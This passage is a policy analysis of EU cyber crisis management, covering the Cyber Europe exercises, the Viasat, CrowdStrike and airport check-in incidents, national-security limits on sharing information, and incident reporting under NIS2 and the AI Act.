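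The exercise was also supposed to test how quickly the CSIRTs Network and EU-CyCLONe communicate and whether the information they exchange is complete. The report gives no communication times and no separate finding for either network, only a general statement that the exercise met its key objectives. Its analysis of social media posts about the exercise found that 62% were positive.

### Railways and ports in 2026

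The scenario for Cyber Europe 2026 resembled the ports case, but on a larger scale. According to ENISA's *Cyber Europe 2026* (2026), attackers disabled port logistics and navigation systems, which stopped cargo and caused near-collisions. Cross-border trains also stopped. Ransomware hit transport authorities and ticket services, and activists used leaked passenger data to spread disinformation. The incidents hit all the member states at once, which made it harder for any country to get help from its neighbours.

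The United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine also took part, according to the European Commission's *EU-wide cyber exercise tests response to attacks on rail and maritime networks* (2026). In Luxembourg, the office for national protection coordinated the exercise, according to the Luxembourg government's *Luxembourg participates in the pan-European cybersecurity exercise Cyber Europe 2026* (2026). In Romania, the national cyber agency coordinated it.

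Published counts of how many people took part in Cyber Europe 2026 differ widely. ENISA counts over 5,000 participants, but the Romanian agency counted just over 950 players across Europe (AGERPRES, *Over 950 cybersecurity experts participate in Cyber Europe 2026 international exercise*, 2026). The Swiss cybersecurity centre put the number at around 1,000 (NCSC, *"Cyber Europe 2026" exercise*, 2026). ENISA may have included planners and people who helped the players at their organisations, but none of the three explains its figure.

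This was the first EU-wide test of the 2025 Blueprint and the first time that Cyber Europe included the EU Cybersecurity Reserve. Players were expected to follow ENISA's procedure for requesting help from the Reserve. This can show whether officials know which form to send and to whom, but it is a weak test of whether responders would arrive in time. In the Blueprint, the Council of the European Union set a target for the Reserve to deploy its services within 24 hours of a request, but the Cyber Solidarity Act gives ENISA 48 hours just to reply. ENISA hasn't said whether any firm sent people during the exercise, or how long a reply took.

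### Whether ministers took part

In the Blueprint, the Council had invited ENISA to include the political level in this exercise and to arrange its participation with the Council presidency, which Cyprus then held. There is no public evidence that any minister took part. The Commission lists "policymakers" among the participants, which could mean anyone from a minister to a junior official. Cyprus chaired EU-CyCLONe during the exercise. The Digital Security Authority's *The Office of the Commissioner of Electronic Communications and Postal Regulation (OCECPR)* (2026) describes its coordination as both operational and political, but the network's members are crisis managers.

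The Council's agendas don't show whether ministers took part in the exercise. The Council of the European Union's *Notice of meeting and provisional agenda* (2026) for 1 June lists an ENISA briefing on the exercise for the working party on cyber issues, where national officials meet. The exercise was on the working party's agenda again on 22 June, when ENISA and CERT-EU were expected to attend. On 11 June, the second day of the exercise, the working party's cyber attachés met in Ayia Napa, Cyprus. The agenda for that meeting covers cyber defence and NIS2 but not the exercise. Ministers may still have joined unannounced, though governments usually like to publicise their involvement.

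If ministers didn't take part, the exercise left out the least practised step, in which a presidency has to decide whether to activate the IPCR on the basis of an unfinished assessment. Officials can't fully rehearse that decision for a minister. Ministers may have had another chance in the autumn, in the EU Integrated Resolve exercise. The Brussels Times reports that it tested the EU's general crisis mechanisms, but not who took part or whether the scenario included a large cyberattack.

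There also appears to be no public after-action report on Cyber Europe 2026 yet. The report on the June 2024 exercise came out on 10 December that year (ENISA, 2024), so the delay is not unusual. ENISA has promised reports on the lessons of the 2026 edition, which the Commission wants to use to improve how the Blueprint works.

### From a lesson to a rule

The clearest case of an exercise leading to a law is still the first BlueOLEx, in 2019, which helped bring about EU-CyCLONe and, later, its legal basis in NIS2. At BlueOLEx 2024 in Rome, governments' senior cyber officials discussed information sharing and the criteria for escalating an incident, and ENISA announced that the lessons would feed into the revision of the Blueprint. In negotiations a few months later, governments replaced the Commission's planned crisis vocabulary with a common severity scale, which is meant to improve information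 sharing. The discussion in Rome may have influenced this change, but no public document links the two. In its account of the Blueprint's background, the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium also credits Cyber Europe and EU-CyCLEs, an exercise held under the French presidency, with "valuable lessons", but doesn't specify them.

Other lessons seem not to have led to changes so far. In the Blueprint, the Council asked the CSIRTs Network and EU-CyCLONe to address the problems that exercises had identified, "especially those concerning the cooperation among the networks". This suggests that exercises had revealed such problems by June 2025, although the public report on Cyber Europe 2024 doesn't describe them. In September 2026, the EU's Court of Auditors found that the CSIRTs Network still had no formal method for working with its partners.

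The Blueprint is meant to make follow-up more systematic. Each year the Commission should compile a rolling programme of cyber exercises, with help from ENISA and after consulting both networks. The first was due by 6 June 2026, four days before Cyber Europe began, and the next is due by 31 March 2027. The programme should include scenarios from the EU's joint risk assessments and exercises with companies and NATO. It should also take account of civil protection exercises, which could help officials rehearse a flood and a cyberattack together, as a real crisis might combine them.

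ENISA should then collect the lessons and propose how to act on them, and the networks should change their procedures quickly where necessary. The Council may, but need not, ask the networks' chairs and ENISA to explain what they have done, and the Blueprint doesn't require anyone to publish the answers. A public list of lessons, each with an owner and a deadline, would make it easier to notice when a problem like the missing gas procedure goes unsolved.

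### What a successful exercise proves

Exercises are a good way to find practical faults. They can reveal, with little harm done, that a CSIRT can't open an encrypted message or that two authorities each think the other is responsible for warning a member state. People who have worked together in an exercise may also find it easier to call one another in a real crisis.

A good result is weaker evidence than a bad one, partly because participants know when the exercise will happen. ENISA announced the 2026 sectors and a scenario outline in advance on its *Cyber Europe* page. An organisation could put its best people on duty and check its contact list the week before, whereas real attackers often prefer holidays and weekends.

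The evaluators also have a stake in the result. ENISA organises Cyber Europe, runs the secretariat of both networks and writes the report. Romania's cyber agency helped prepare the 2026 exercise and supplied players. The Swiss centre declared its participation a success on 12 June, one day after the exercise ended, although it planned to analyse the findings over the following weeks. This doesn't mean the evaluations are dishonest, and ENISA's 2024 report is more credible because it contains several unflattering findings. But ENISA chooses what to publish, and outsiders can't check the observers' notes.

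Much of the good news in that report comes from players' self-assessments, which reflect their confidence but not necessarily their skill. 92% felt that the exercise had significantly improved their readiness. The surveys covered at least 64% of players, and those who skipped them may have been less enthusiastic. About 60% of players who had taken part before felt prepared or extremely prepared for the exercise, compared with 30% of newcomers. Practice may have helped them, but organisations that were already well prepared may also be more likely to return.

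The exercises' biggest limitation is that countries risk very little by sharing information in them. In the hospital laboratory case, Croatia would lose nothing by reporting that two imaginary hospitals had closed their emergency departments. In a real attack, the same report could expose poor security, embarrass a health minister before an election or help the attackers. Even a perfect exercise therefore can't show that Croatia would send the report in a real attack.

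This makes the failures of 2024 more worrying. Some teams were reluctant to share information even though it was invented. If energy companies don't warn their foreign counterparts in an exercise designed to practise cooperation, it is hard to be confident that they would in a real attack. Deliberate time pressure and some players' confusion about their roles could explain some of the failures, and observers may have missed some exchanges between companies.

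Better measurement would help with some of these problems, though not with the drawbacks of sharing. ENISA could phone every national crisis authority without warning at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and publish the share that answered within 15 minutes. It already offers to let countries replay parts of a scenario, which would show whether a fix had worked. After the 2024 exercise, ENISA planned a dashboard to track when each inject arrived and whether players dealt with it, partly to rely less on their self-assessments. The dashboard was due before summer 2026 if the budget allowed. If ENISA built it in time, the report on the 2026 exercise could include how long news of an attack in one country took to reach the next, a figure missing from the last report.

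## Three real incidents: Viasat, CrowdStrike and the 2025 airport check-in attack

Real incidents put governments under pressures that exercises leave out, such as stranded passengers and suppliers who won't talk. Three cases are especially useful because each began at one American company and affected customers across Europe. Attackers disabled Viasat's satellite modems in February 2022, CrowdStrike released a faulty software update in July 2024, and ransomware hit Collins Aerospace's airport check-in software in September 2025.

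### Viasat, February 2022

Viasat's KA-SAT satellite network provides broadband in Europe and around the Mediterranean. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, attackers began knocking its customers' modems offline. According to PortSwigger's *Russia behind cyber-attack on satellite internet network KA-SAT that disrupted Ukrainian infrastructure*, government websites and banks in Ukraine suffered outages.

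The attackers used a wiper, malware that erases what a device needs to run. *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, a legal case file from CCDCOE, the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, notes that the attackers did not compromise the satellite or its ground stations, and that there was no evidence of access to users' data. They apparently aimed to cut communications in Ukraine.

But the same network served customers in the EU. OODA Loop quotes a US statement that the attack disabled tens of thousands of terminals outside Ukraine, including some that support wind turbines. The German manufacturer Enercon lost remote control of about 5,800 turbines in central Europe. The turbines kept generating electricity automatically, but if one stopped, a technician might have had to drive out to it.

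| Date in 2022 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | The attack begins, and Russia invades Ukraine |
| 27 February | The Council presidency activates the IPCR in full because of the war |
| 15 March | The monitoring group NetBlocks still sees heavy disruption on KA-SAT |
| 17 March | Two US agencies warn of threats to satellite networks |
| 31 March | The security company SentinelOne publishes an analysis of the wiper, and Viasat confirms its use |
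| 10 May | The EU and several allies blame Russia |

Viasat says that it largely stabilised the network within hours and fully within several days. This and the NetBlocks finding that Maundrill (2022) reports could both be true, although they seem hard to reconcile. Stabilising a network can protect the modems that still work, but a wiped modem stays offline until someone reloads its software or replaces it. Customers would have cared more about the wiped modems.

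Viasat and the incident-response firm Mandiant did the main technical work. The CSIRTs Network could help by collecting reports from affected countries and warning other satellite users. EU-CyCLONe was 17 months old and did not yet have a legal basis, but its members could compare side effects such as the loss of contact with turbines. Public accounts contain little about what either network exchanged, and it is unclear whether either raised its alert level for this attack. Both had good reason to watch for all kinds of Russian attacks that week, so even a dated alert would be hard to link to the attack on KA-SAT.

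The IPCR was fully active three days after the attack, but only because of the invasion, so the Viasat case can't show whether officials would have escalated a similar attack in peacetime. Cyber information can still reach ministers when the IPCR is activated for other reasons. ENISA's *2025 Consolidated Annual Activity Report* (2026) mentions that in 2025 the agency was still contributing to ISAA reports on the war.

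### Why the EU took until May to blame Russia

The EU issued its declaration 75 days after the attack, calling the attack "yet another example of Russia's continued pattern of irresponsible behaviour". No official explanation for the delay appears to be public, so the reasons have to be inferred from the dates.

The shortage of published evidence explains less than half of the delay, because another 40 days passed after SentinelOne's analysis came out on day 35. According to EuRepoC's *Major Cyber Incident* profile of the attack, the company found similarities between the wiper, called AcidRain, and VPNFilter, malware widely linked to the GRU group Sandworm. Similar code is only a clue, because one group can copy another. Governments may also have had better evidence from their intelligence services, perhaps much earlier.

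The EU needed all 27 governments to agree, which takes time. But they had adopted heavy sanctions against Russia within days of the invasion, so a general reluctance to blame Moscow probably doesn't explain the delay. Some governments may have wanted firmer proof about this particular attack.

There is stronger evidence of coordination with allies. The United States, Britain, Canada and Estonia blamed Russia on the same day as the EU, according to the Reuters report that OODA Loop quotes. That is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so some of these governments must have waited for others. It isn't clear from the dates who waited for whom.

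There was also little urgency, because Russia was already under far heavier sanctions than any it could expect for disabling modems, and Viasat didn't need to know the culprit to replace the modems. The delay probably did no practical harm. A similar delay would matter more if the EU wanted to warn off an attacker during an ongoing campaign.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors computers for signs of an attack. On Friday 19 July 2024, the company sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers. According to Cydea, a security consultancy, machines were at risk if they connected for updates between 04:09 and 05:27 UTC. This was 06:09 to 07:27 in Brussels, so the risk period ended before most offices opened.

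About 8.5 million machines crashed in the CrowdStrike outage. *Following July's CrowdStrike outage* (2024), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, lists government services, emergency operations, transport, payment systems and financial markets among the areas disrupted.

The cause was not obvious to everyone at first, partly because Microsoft's Azure cloud had suffered a separate outage the day before, as CRS's *The July 19th Global IT Outages* (2024) describes. An official who saw airlines, banks and hospitals fail together could reasonably have suspected an attack. The CSIRTs Network is useful here because a team that has examined a crashed machine can tell 26 other countries that they don't need to look for an intruder.

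CrowdStrike supplied the fix, but technicians often had to apply it by hand, because a computer that crashes whenever it starts can't easily download anything. If each repair takes 15 minutes, one technician can repair 32 machines in an eight-hour day. Ten technicians would need ten days to repair 3,200 crashed machines at a hospital group. Once the instructions were available, many organisations mainly needed more people to follow them.

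On the day of the outage, ENISA's chief operating officer, Hans de Vries, said the agency was "in continuous contact with EU member states" to understand the impact and would take further action if they asked (Euronews, 2024). It is unclear how many governments asked, or what the two networks did over the following weekend. Most governments hadn't yet implemented NIS2, so their companies didn't have to send a 24-hour early warning.

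The US response better shows what a coordinating body can add when the vendor holds the fix. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, held virtual meetings with over 1,000 representatives of federal agencies (CISA, 2024). CrowdStrike was already a member of CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with industry, so CISA could work with the company on updates and repair guidance. CISA also analysed whether attackers could exploit the outage, for example by offering fake repair tools. However, this is CISA's account of its own success, and meeting attendance is a poor measure of how many computers were restored sooner.

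ENISA's nearest equivalent is its cyber partnership programme, which had nine members in 2025. Members answered 67% of ENISA's requests for information that year, just above the 65% target. That overall rate would mean little in another outage like CrowdStrike's, because officials would need answers from one particular company, which might not be a member.

Perhaps crisis managers also helped governments decide which hospitals or airports should get technicians first. Without evidence of such decisions, it is difficult to credit the European networks with more than shared awareness in this case. Shared awareness still has some value, since it can keep 27 governments from each spending a morning investigating an attack that didn't happen.

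### Airport check-in, September 2025

The third case closely resembles the invented attack on the container ports. Collins Aerospace runs MUSE, a system that lets several airlines share check-in desks, self-service kiosks and bag-drop machines. Computer Weekly reported that the attack apparently came to light late on Friday 19 September 2025. On Saturday it was disrupting airports including London Heathrow, Berlin, Brussels and Dublin.

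Airport staff switched to manual processing, according to Bloomberg's *Ransomware Hack Caused European Airport Delays, Canceled Flights* (2025). This kept many flights moving, but airlines had to cancel or postpone others. *European airports disruption due to ransomware* (Taha, Hubenko and Fatimah, 2025) reported that passengers in Brussels faced delays of several hours.

On Monday 22 September ENISA confirmed that the cause was a "third-party ransomware incident". The agency said it couldn't yet share further details, according to the cybersecurity news site teiss. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was working with Collins and the UK transport department. Collins and its parent company, RTX, had said little except that they were responding to an incident.

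It is much harder to find out who told ENISA. An airport or airline could have reported the attack to its national CSIRT, which could then have informed ENISA and other countries. Collins or the British authorities could also have contacted ENISA directly. If an airport became aware of a significant incident late on Friday, NIS2 would have required an early warning by late Saturday and a fuller notification within 72 hours, by late Monday. Bloomberg published ENISA's confirmation at 12:54 UTC on Monday, so somebody had told the agency the cause before the deadline for the fuller notification.

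In this case, these deadlines may not have ensured the "rapid situational awareness and cross-border coordination" that Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, credits them with. Of the three EU countries with badly affected airports in these reports, only Belgium had a national law implementing NIS2 at the time. Germany and Ireland still applied older reporting rules, so officials in Brussels couldn't count on Berlin and Dublin airports having the same deadlines as Belgian ones.

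It is also unclear whether anyone treated the attack as large-scale. ENISA called it a "third-party ransomware incident", which doesn't indicate its scale. The attack probably met the two-country test, since cancelled flights and long queues in Belgium, Germany and Ireland would be a significant impact on most readings. An official could argue that the impact was not significant because airports kept working by hand and nobody's safety was at risk. Under the Blueprint, then just over three months old, the CSIRTs Network should have advised EU-CyCLONe even if the incident was only *potentially* large-scale. If it did, no one appears to have published the advice.

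The evidence is firmer for the political level, since no presidency has activated the IPCR for a cyber incident. ENISA's annual report mentions contributions to ISAA reports on Ukraine, the Israel–Hamas war and the European elections, but not on this attack. Ministers may have discussed it elsewhere. Denmark, which held the presidency at the time of the attack, rehearsed political coordination that half-year in a tabletop exercise for the Council's working party on cyber issues. According to ENISA, it was the first exercise to focus on the political level.

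Ministers may not have been able to help much that weekend. Collins had to restore MUSE, and each airport had to find enough staff to check in passengers by hand. Warning other airports that used MUSE to prepare paper boarding passes might have been more useful than a meeting of ministers. The two networks were well placed to circulate this warning, but only if Collins told them who its customers were.

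### An attack on the Commission in 2026

In November 2026, attackers targeted the European Commission's internal human resources systems. Euronews' *EU Commission hit by large-scale cyberattack with data leakage unknown* (2026) reported that EU experts did not yet know whether the attackers had obtained sensitive personal data. A day later, Euronews' *Commission staff angered by lack of communication on cyberattack* (2026) reported complaints from the people whose data was at risk.

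The attack may not meet the legal definition of a large-scale incident, despite the headline's use of the term. It hit one institution, and there is no public sign that it disrupted services in two countries. The case tests how CERT-EU and the Commission handle a breach of the Commission's own systems. That response is easier to coordinate than one to an outage in several countries at once. The staff's complaint is still awkward for the Commission, since the Blueprint relies on the Commission to pass information between crisis bodies.

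Other incidents in 2026 look more like the cumulative strain that EuRepoC's researchers describe. Euronews' *Hot freezers, lost GPS and fake bombs* (2026) described a month of attacks in which only three of the incidents a tech industry group counted had a known culprit. Martin reported that in September von der Leyen had pointed to incidents in Denmark, Lithuania and Poland and said the EU's systems "were made for a different world". The three earlier cases are a better guide to what happens when many countries lose the same service at once.

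### What the networks could and couldn't change

| | Viasat | CrowdStrike | Collins Aerospace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Wiper attack, which the EU blames on Russia | Faulty update | Ransomware |
| Speed | Modems failed around the start of the invasion | Faulty file went out for 78 minutes | Disruption spread overnight |
| Who held the remedy | Viasat, which had to restore service and replace modems | CrowdStrike for the fix, customers' technicians for the repairs | Collins for the software, airports for manual check-in |
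| Highest EU level publicly known to have acted | Political, through the May declaration and the IPCR for the war | ENISA, in contact with governments | ENISA, which confirmed the cause |

In all three cases, the supplier held information or software that nobody else could replace. European officials could share a warning, but they couldn't rebuild MUSE or write CrowdStrike's fix. This is some reason to improve the networks' contacts with suppliers, even before speeding up escalation. ENISA (2026) also warns that incidents at software suppliers, service providers and cloud companies can have wide effects on their customers.

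The networks had little chance of preventing the initial damage. CrowdStrike's update had done its harm before crisis managers in Brussels could have responded. But recovery often takes days or weeks, which gives EU-CyCLONe time to compare needs and governments time to lend staff. A realistic test of the system is therefore whether the last hospital or airport to recover does so sooner than it would have alone.

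The CrowdStrike outage began early on a Friday, and the airport attack continued through a weekend. In its report on 2025, ENISA says it should train staff from outside the networks' secretariat to help during busy periods and escalations. The CSIRTs Network's leadership told the agency that continuous support requires adequate resources. This suggests that the secretariat could be stretched if two such incidents overlapped.

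The comparison provides weaker evidence about the role of ministers. Their clearest contribution was to blame Russia for the Viasat attack in May 2022, which they could do because a state was responsible. The IPCR was not activated for CrowdStrike or the airport attack, perhaps because the lower levels were enough or because officials hesitated to involve ministers. Determining which would require records of what crisis managers knew on the first day and whom they told.

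The three cases also can't show whether the EU's crisis response has improved. The rules changed between incidents, but so did the cause and the repair needed. A faster response to ransomware than to wiped modems therefore wouldn't prove that the later rules worked better.

ENISA publishes some figures on its support, but they measure activity and opinion. In 2025 it recorded 81.3% use of its platforms for the CSIRTs Network and 63.4% for EU-CyCLONe. Recipients rated the timeliness of its threat reports 3.9 out of 5 on average. However, only 49 of the 660 people surveyed replied, and busy or dissatisfied readers may have been less likely to answer.

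A timeline of the airport weekend would be more informative, especially if it showed when other MUSE customers received a warning. If the warning came after passengers had started queuing, the networks would know to fix that delay first.

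## National security and the limits of voluntary sharing

Governments hold much of the information outsiders would need to reconstruct the events of the airport weekend, such as when each CSIRT first knew the cause and whom it told. EU law often lets governments withhold this information, even from one another and even during an attack.

### What governments may withhold

Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. The European Court of Auditors (2023) cited this article in its opinion on the Cyber Solidarity Act, but added that large incidents could make "common action at EU level" necessary.

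Under Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, no member state has to supply information if it considers that disclosure would harm the essential interests of its security. The words "it considers" leave the first judgement to the government concerned. The Commission or another member state can challenge a suspected abuse in the EU's Court of Justice, but a ruling takes months or years, so the government's own view prevails during an attack.

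Article 2 of NIS2 and the directive's definitions apply these principles to cybersecurity:

| Body or information | Position under NIS2 |
|---|---|
| Armed forces, intelligence services and police | Outside the directive |
| Parliaments, courts and central banks | Outside the directive's definition of public administration |
| Companies that work in defence, security or law enforcement, or serve only the public bodies active there | The government may exempt that work from the security and reporting duties |
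| Information whose disclosure would harm essential interests of national security, public security or defence | Nobody has to supply it |

The last row has the widest scope because it also covers information about organisations that must otherwise obey NIS2. In the ports case, some containers stuck in Poland might hold ammunition for Ukraine. Poland would still have to tell the other affected countries about the attack, but it could leave out which ships carry the ammunition, and few people would object.

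Croatia would have a much weaker case for hiding the poor passwords at its two hospitals, since avoiding embarrassment is not an essential security interest. But the other governments can't see what Croatia has withheld, so they can't easily judge whether its reason is good.

The exclusions can also hide the first sign of an attack. Suppose an army's technicians find unfamiliar malware on a server that runs the same software the hospital laboratories use. NIS2 doesn't require the army to report it, so the CSIRT learns of it only if someone decides to share it.

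### Should, encouraged, invited

The Blueprint adds no duty to share. Its German version, the Council of the European Union's *Empfehlung des Rates für einen EU-Konzeptentwurf für das Cyberkrisenmanagement* (2025), cites Articles 114 and 292 of the treaty as its legal basis. Article 292 empowers the Council to adopt recommendations, so even the Blueprint's strongest verb, "should", creates no obligation.

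The verbs still differ in tone, and in these examples they get softer as the information gets closer to defence. The CSIRTs Network "should" advise EU-CyCLONe that an incident may be large-scale. The Council "encourages" CSIRTs, crisis authorities and regulators to share what they know about such an incident, but only "invites" a country to mention that it is using military responders.

A government that ignores any of these requests breaks no law unless the request repeats an existing legal duty, such as the NIS2 duty to inform other affected countries. National courts must take recommendations into account when they interpret related laws, but they are unlikely to rule on a crisis manager's failure to make a phone call.

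### Why a country might keep quiet

Croatia has reason to hesitate before reporting its two closed emergency departments, because doing so would reveal a weakness to voters and perhaps to other attackers.

Sharing information could also expose a source. Croatia may know which server controls the ransomware because an informer in the gang gave it the address. If 26 other countries suddenly block that address, the gang may identify the informer. The address might instead have come from an allied intelligence service, which normally decides who else may see its information, so Croatia might not be free to share it.

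Governments may also hold back information to avoid early publicity. The Croatian health minister, for example, may want hospitals to phone their patients before the news breaks, and can't count on them having time to do so once officials in other capitals know.

Finally, Croatia has to trust every recipient. Suppose each of the other 26 governments has a 1% chance of leaking the report, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one leaks it is 1 − 0.99²⁶, or about 23%. With five recipients, it would be about 5%. Governments therefore have a good reason to phone a few trusted partners instead of using an EU-wide channel, but those partners may not include the country that most needs the warning.

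In a 2019 briefing paper, the European Court of Auditors called trust essential to cyber resilience and noted that the Commission considered coordination insufficient. The auditors' work in 2026 suggests one reason for continued distrust. Muncaster reports that nobody was vetting organisations that received EU cybersecurity funding, so the auditors saw a risk that sensitive information could reach authorities outside the EU.

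### The arithmetic of going first

These reasons can stop a country from sharing even when every country would gain if they all shared. Suppose each of the four countries in the laboratory case knows something useful about the attack. Sending a report costs the sender the equivalent of €4 million in embarrassment and risk, and saves each of the other three €2 million. Each report therefore saves the others €6 million in total, which is more than the €4 million it costs the sender.

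If all four report, each receives €6 million of benefit, pays €4 million and comes out €2 million ahead. But Croatia does better by keeping quiet, whatever the others do:

| The other three countries | Croatia reports | Croatia keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| All report | Gains €2 million | Gains €6 million |
| None report | Loses €4 million | Gains nothing |

The other three face the same choice, so all four may withhold their reports and gain nothing. The same problem arises with other figures, as long as reporting has a downside for the sender, brings it no direct benefit, and benefits the others combined by more than that downside.

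Repeated contact can change this. Suppose the four countries expect more attacks, and sharing ends for good once anyone is caught holding back. If Croatia holds back in the first attack and is caught, it gains €6 million once and nothing afterwards. If it keeps reporting, it gains €2 million per attack, so it draws level after three attacks and is ahead after four. This works only if nobody knows which attack will be the last. Otherwise, Croatia would have nothing to lose by holding back in that one, and the others could foresee it.

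The threat works only if the others notice when Croatia keeps quiet. Suppose each attack has a 90% chance of being followed by another, which means ten attacks on average. Croatia can then expect to gain €20 million by always reporting. If the others notice only one silence in five, the chance that another attack comes and they are still sharing is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. By always keeping quiet, Croatia can expect to gain €6 million ÷ (1 − 0.72), or about €21 million, which is again slightly more than it gains by reporting.

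It is hard to tell when a country is withholding information because it looks much like a country with nothing to report. Repeated contact makes withholding easier to notice, but it helps CSIRT analysts more than crisis managers. Analysts exchange data daily and soon learn who never contributes, whereas crisis managers may go years between serious attacks.

The other way to encourage sharing is to reduce the sender's costs or increase its benefits. Sending a file fingerprint without the victim's name might cost Croatia only €1 million. If a better-equipped CSIRT sends back an analysis worth €3 million, Croatia gains €2 million even if the two teams never share anything again. Impact assessments are harder to make anonymous, so sharing is probably more difficult for crisis managers than for engineers.

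### The auditors' verdict

On 21 September 2026 the European Court of Auditors published Special Report 19/2026, *Detecting and responding to cybersecurity incidents*. It concluded that EU action only partly helps countries to detect and respond to significant and large-scale incidents. According to RTP, the auditors said the EU's networks and mechanisms fall short of their full potential because of scarce data sharing, shortcomings in reporting and considerable delays. The delays include those in setting up the alert system and in writing NIS2 into national law.

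According to Muncaster, the auditors thought that the EU's €1.4 billion cybersecurity budget was doing some good, but that too little information sharing was undermining it. They also found that national security laws restrict what governments can share. Nieuws.nl's *Rekenkamer* (2026) reports that the auditors look mainly to the member states to exchange more information.

Some of the problems they found could discourage even a willing government from sharing information. For example, the CSIRTs Network has no agreed method for working with its partners, so an official who isn't sure whether a report may go to EU-CyCLONe has an easy reason to wait. The wider set of institutions is also complicated. *Navigating the EU Cybersecurity Policy Ecosystem*, interface's guide to the EU's cybersecurity laws and bodies, runs to 261 pages.

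ENISA's threat monitoring also overlaps with the work of the Commission's situation centre. If both ask Croatia about its hospitals, Croatian officials have to answer twice, and more people see the answer. The Cyber Solidarity Act is stricter about avoiding duplication in its own measures. According to a recital in the copy in Lexaris' *Monitoring Gesetzessammlung*, they should "complement and not duplicate" the work of the two networks.

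The harm from poor sharing is harder to measure. RTP reports that the auditors also found weaknesses in how the EU monitors the performance of its cybersecurity work, and Euronews ran the headline "nobody checked if it worked". The auditors could show that governments share little, but without records of when a warning arrived and what it prevented, they probably could not show how many outages more sharing would have shortened.

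National security also can't be the only reason organisations fail to share information. A 2022 audit by the European Court of Auditors found that some EU institutions and agencies did not always give CERT-EU timely information about vulnerabilities and significant incidents, even though they have no national security of their own to protect. The 2024 Cyber Europe exercise likewise produced no evidence that energy companies had warned their foreign counterparts about a simulated attack. Even without the treaty exemption, embarrassment, overwork and unclear procedures would probably prevent many reports from being sent.

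### The January 2026 package

The main proposed remedy is the Commission's January 2026 package. It would revise the Cybersecurity Act, the 2019 law that sets ENISA's mandate, and make targeted amendments to NIS2. Bendiek and colleagues describe its aim as improving cooperation between member states, mainly through the larger role for ENISA in both networks and the shared stores of threat information.

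This could help with two of the problems in the four-country example. ENISA could remove victims' names before passing a report on, so governments would risk less by sending one. Its staff could also compare what governments report with what manufacturers and the press say, and ask Croatia why it hasn't mentioned two closed emergency departments. But Croatia could still refuse to answer, because no regulation or directive can override Article 346 of the treaty. The shared store would also be a valuable target for spies, which might make some intelligence services more cautious.

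As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the European Parliament and the Council have adopted the proposed package.

The French Senate has objected to the larger role for ENISA. It doesn't speak for the French government, but its reasoning is typical of the resistance ENISA faces. The senators accept that the agency should encourage countries to exchange information. But they argue that it should not be given operational powers that national authorities already exercise, notably in incident response, because this would create redundancy and complexity and breach the principle of subsidiarity. They also consider a one-stop shop at ENISA disproportionate.

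The auditors' findings partly support the worry about redundancy. However, the overlap they found was between ENISA and a Commission-run centre, which could equally be a reason to give ENISA the whole task. The subsidiarity argument is strong for repairing a hospital's servers, which is best left to people nearby who know the hospital. It is weaker for comparing reports from 27 countries, since no country can do that alone.

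Governments were similarly cautious about the ENISA reporting portal. The German trade-fair site it-sa 365 (2026) says national reservations have delayed cross-border cyber defence measures.

A less contentious remedy would be to automate the exchange of technical data. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Muncaster that Europe should learn from the US agency CISA, whose Automated Indicator Sharing service sends machine-readable indicators in real time. Krell also wants shared rules for rating how reliable and urgent an indicator is. Many CSIRTs already exchange indicators through MISP, so common rules might add more than another platform. Automation would do little to help countries share impact assessments, because someone still has to decide whether to reveal, for example, that a hospital has closed.

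### Whether a duty to share would work

The EU could also require governments to share more, but those who prefer voluntary sharing can reply that this would make reports less informative. Even if a law obliges Croatia to send a form within 12 hours, an analyst can still leave out a suspicion that the supplier's explanation is wrong. If the form might later be used as evidence that Croatia broke the rules, lawyers will want to check it, and they will probably remove the guesses, which are often the most useful part early in an attack. Analysts might also be less willing to phone each other if every call could count as a formal notification.

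Existing laws allow this kind of caution. The Cyber Resilience Act, for example, lets a CSIRT delay passing a manufacturer's report to other countries in exceptional circumstances, on cybersecurity grounds. A stricter duty on governments to share information would almost certainly need a similar exception, and governments hesitant to share would use it.

Still, thin reports can be useful, like the two short answers the software firm in the ports case could have sent at hour 4. A duty to report only a few such facts would leave lawyers little to remove, and analysts could keep sharing their suspicions informally.

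The EU's own institutions could provide some evidence of how mandatory reporting affects what is shared. The European Commission's proposal for the Blueprint left major incidents at these institutions to a separate law, Regulation 2023/2841. Since January 2024, that regulation has required them to send CERT-EU an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. CERT-EU could compare reports from before and after that date and publish whether they became faster, shorter or less useful. The comparison would not settle whether governments would respond the same way, since they have more reason to withhold information.

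A modest reporting duty could also make it harder for governments to withhold information unnoticed. During a potential large-scale incident, every government could be required to report daily which essential services have stopped, whether it needs help, and whether it is withholding anything on security grounds. Croatia could say that it was withholding information without giving a reason, so the exemption would remain intact. But it could no longer stay silent about its hospitals and hope that nobody asked. It would have to admit that it was holding something back or mislead 26 governments whose help it may need in a later incident.

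## Reporting AI incidents under the AI Act, compared with NIS2

An energy company that suffers a serious power cut has to report it under NIS2, whether the cause was a hacker, a faulty update or an AI system. If an AI system caused it, the company that built the system may also have to report it under the EU's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), which has been in force since August 2024.

The AI Act contains two separate reporting duties. Under Article 73, makers of high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents to national market surveillance authorities, the regulators that check product safety. These systems are finished tools for sensitive uses such as screening job applicants or controlling a power grid. Under Article 55, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the most capable models on which other companies build their own tools, must report serious incidents to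 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models.

The deadlines for reporting an incident depend on the harm. The AI Act sets them for high-risk systems, and the European Commission's *Article 73* page reproduces the text. The deadlines for models are in the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice.

| What the AI led to | High-risk systems | General-purpose models |
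|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | Not on the list | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to someone's health | 15 days | 15 days |
| Infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

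### High-risk systems

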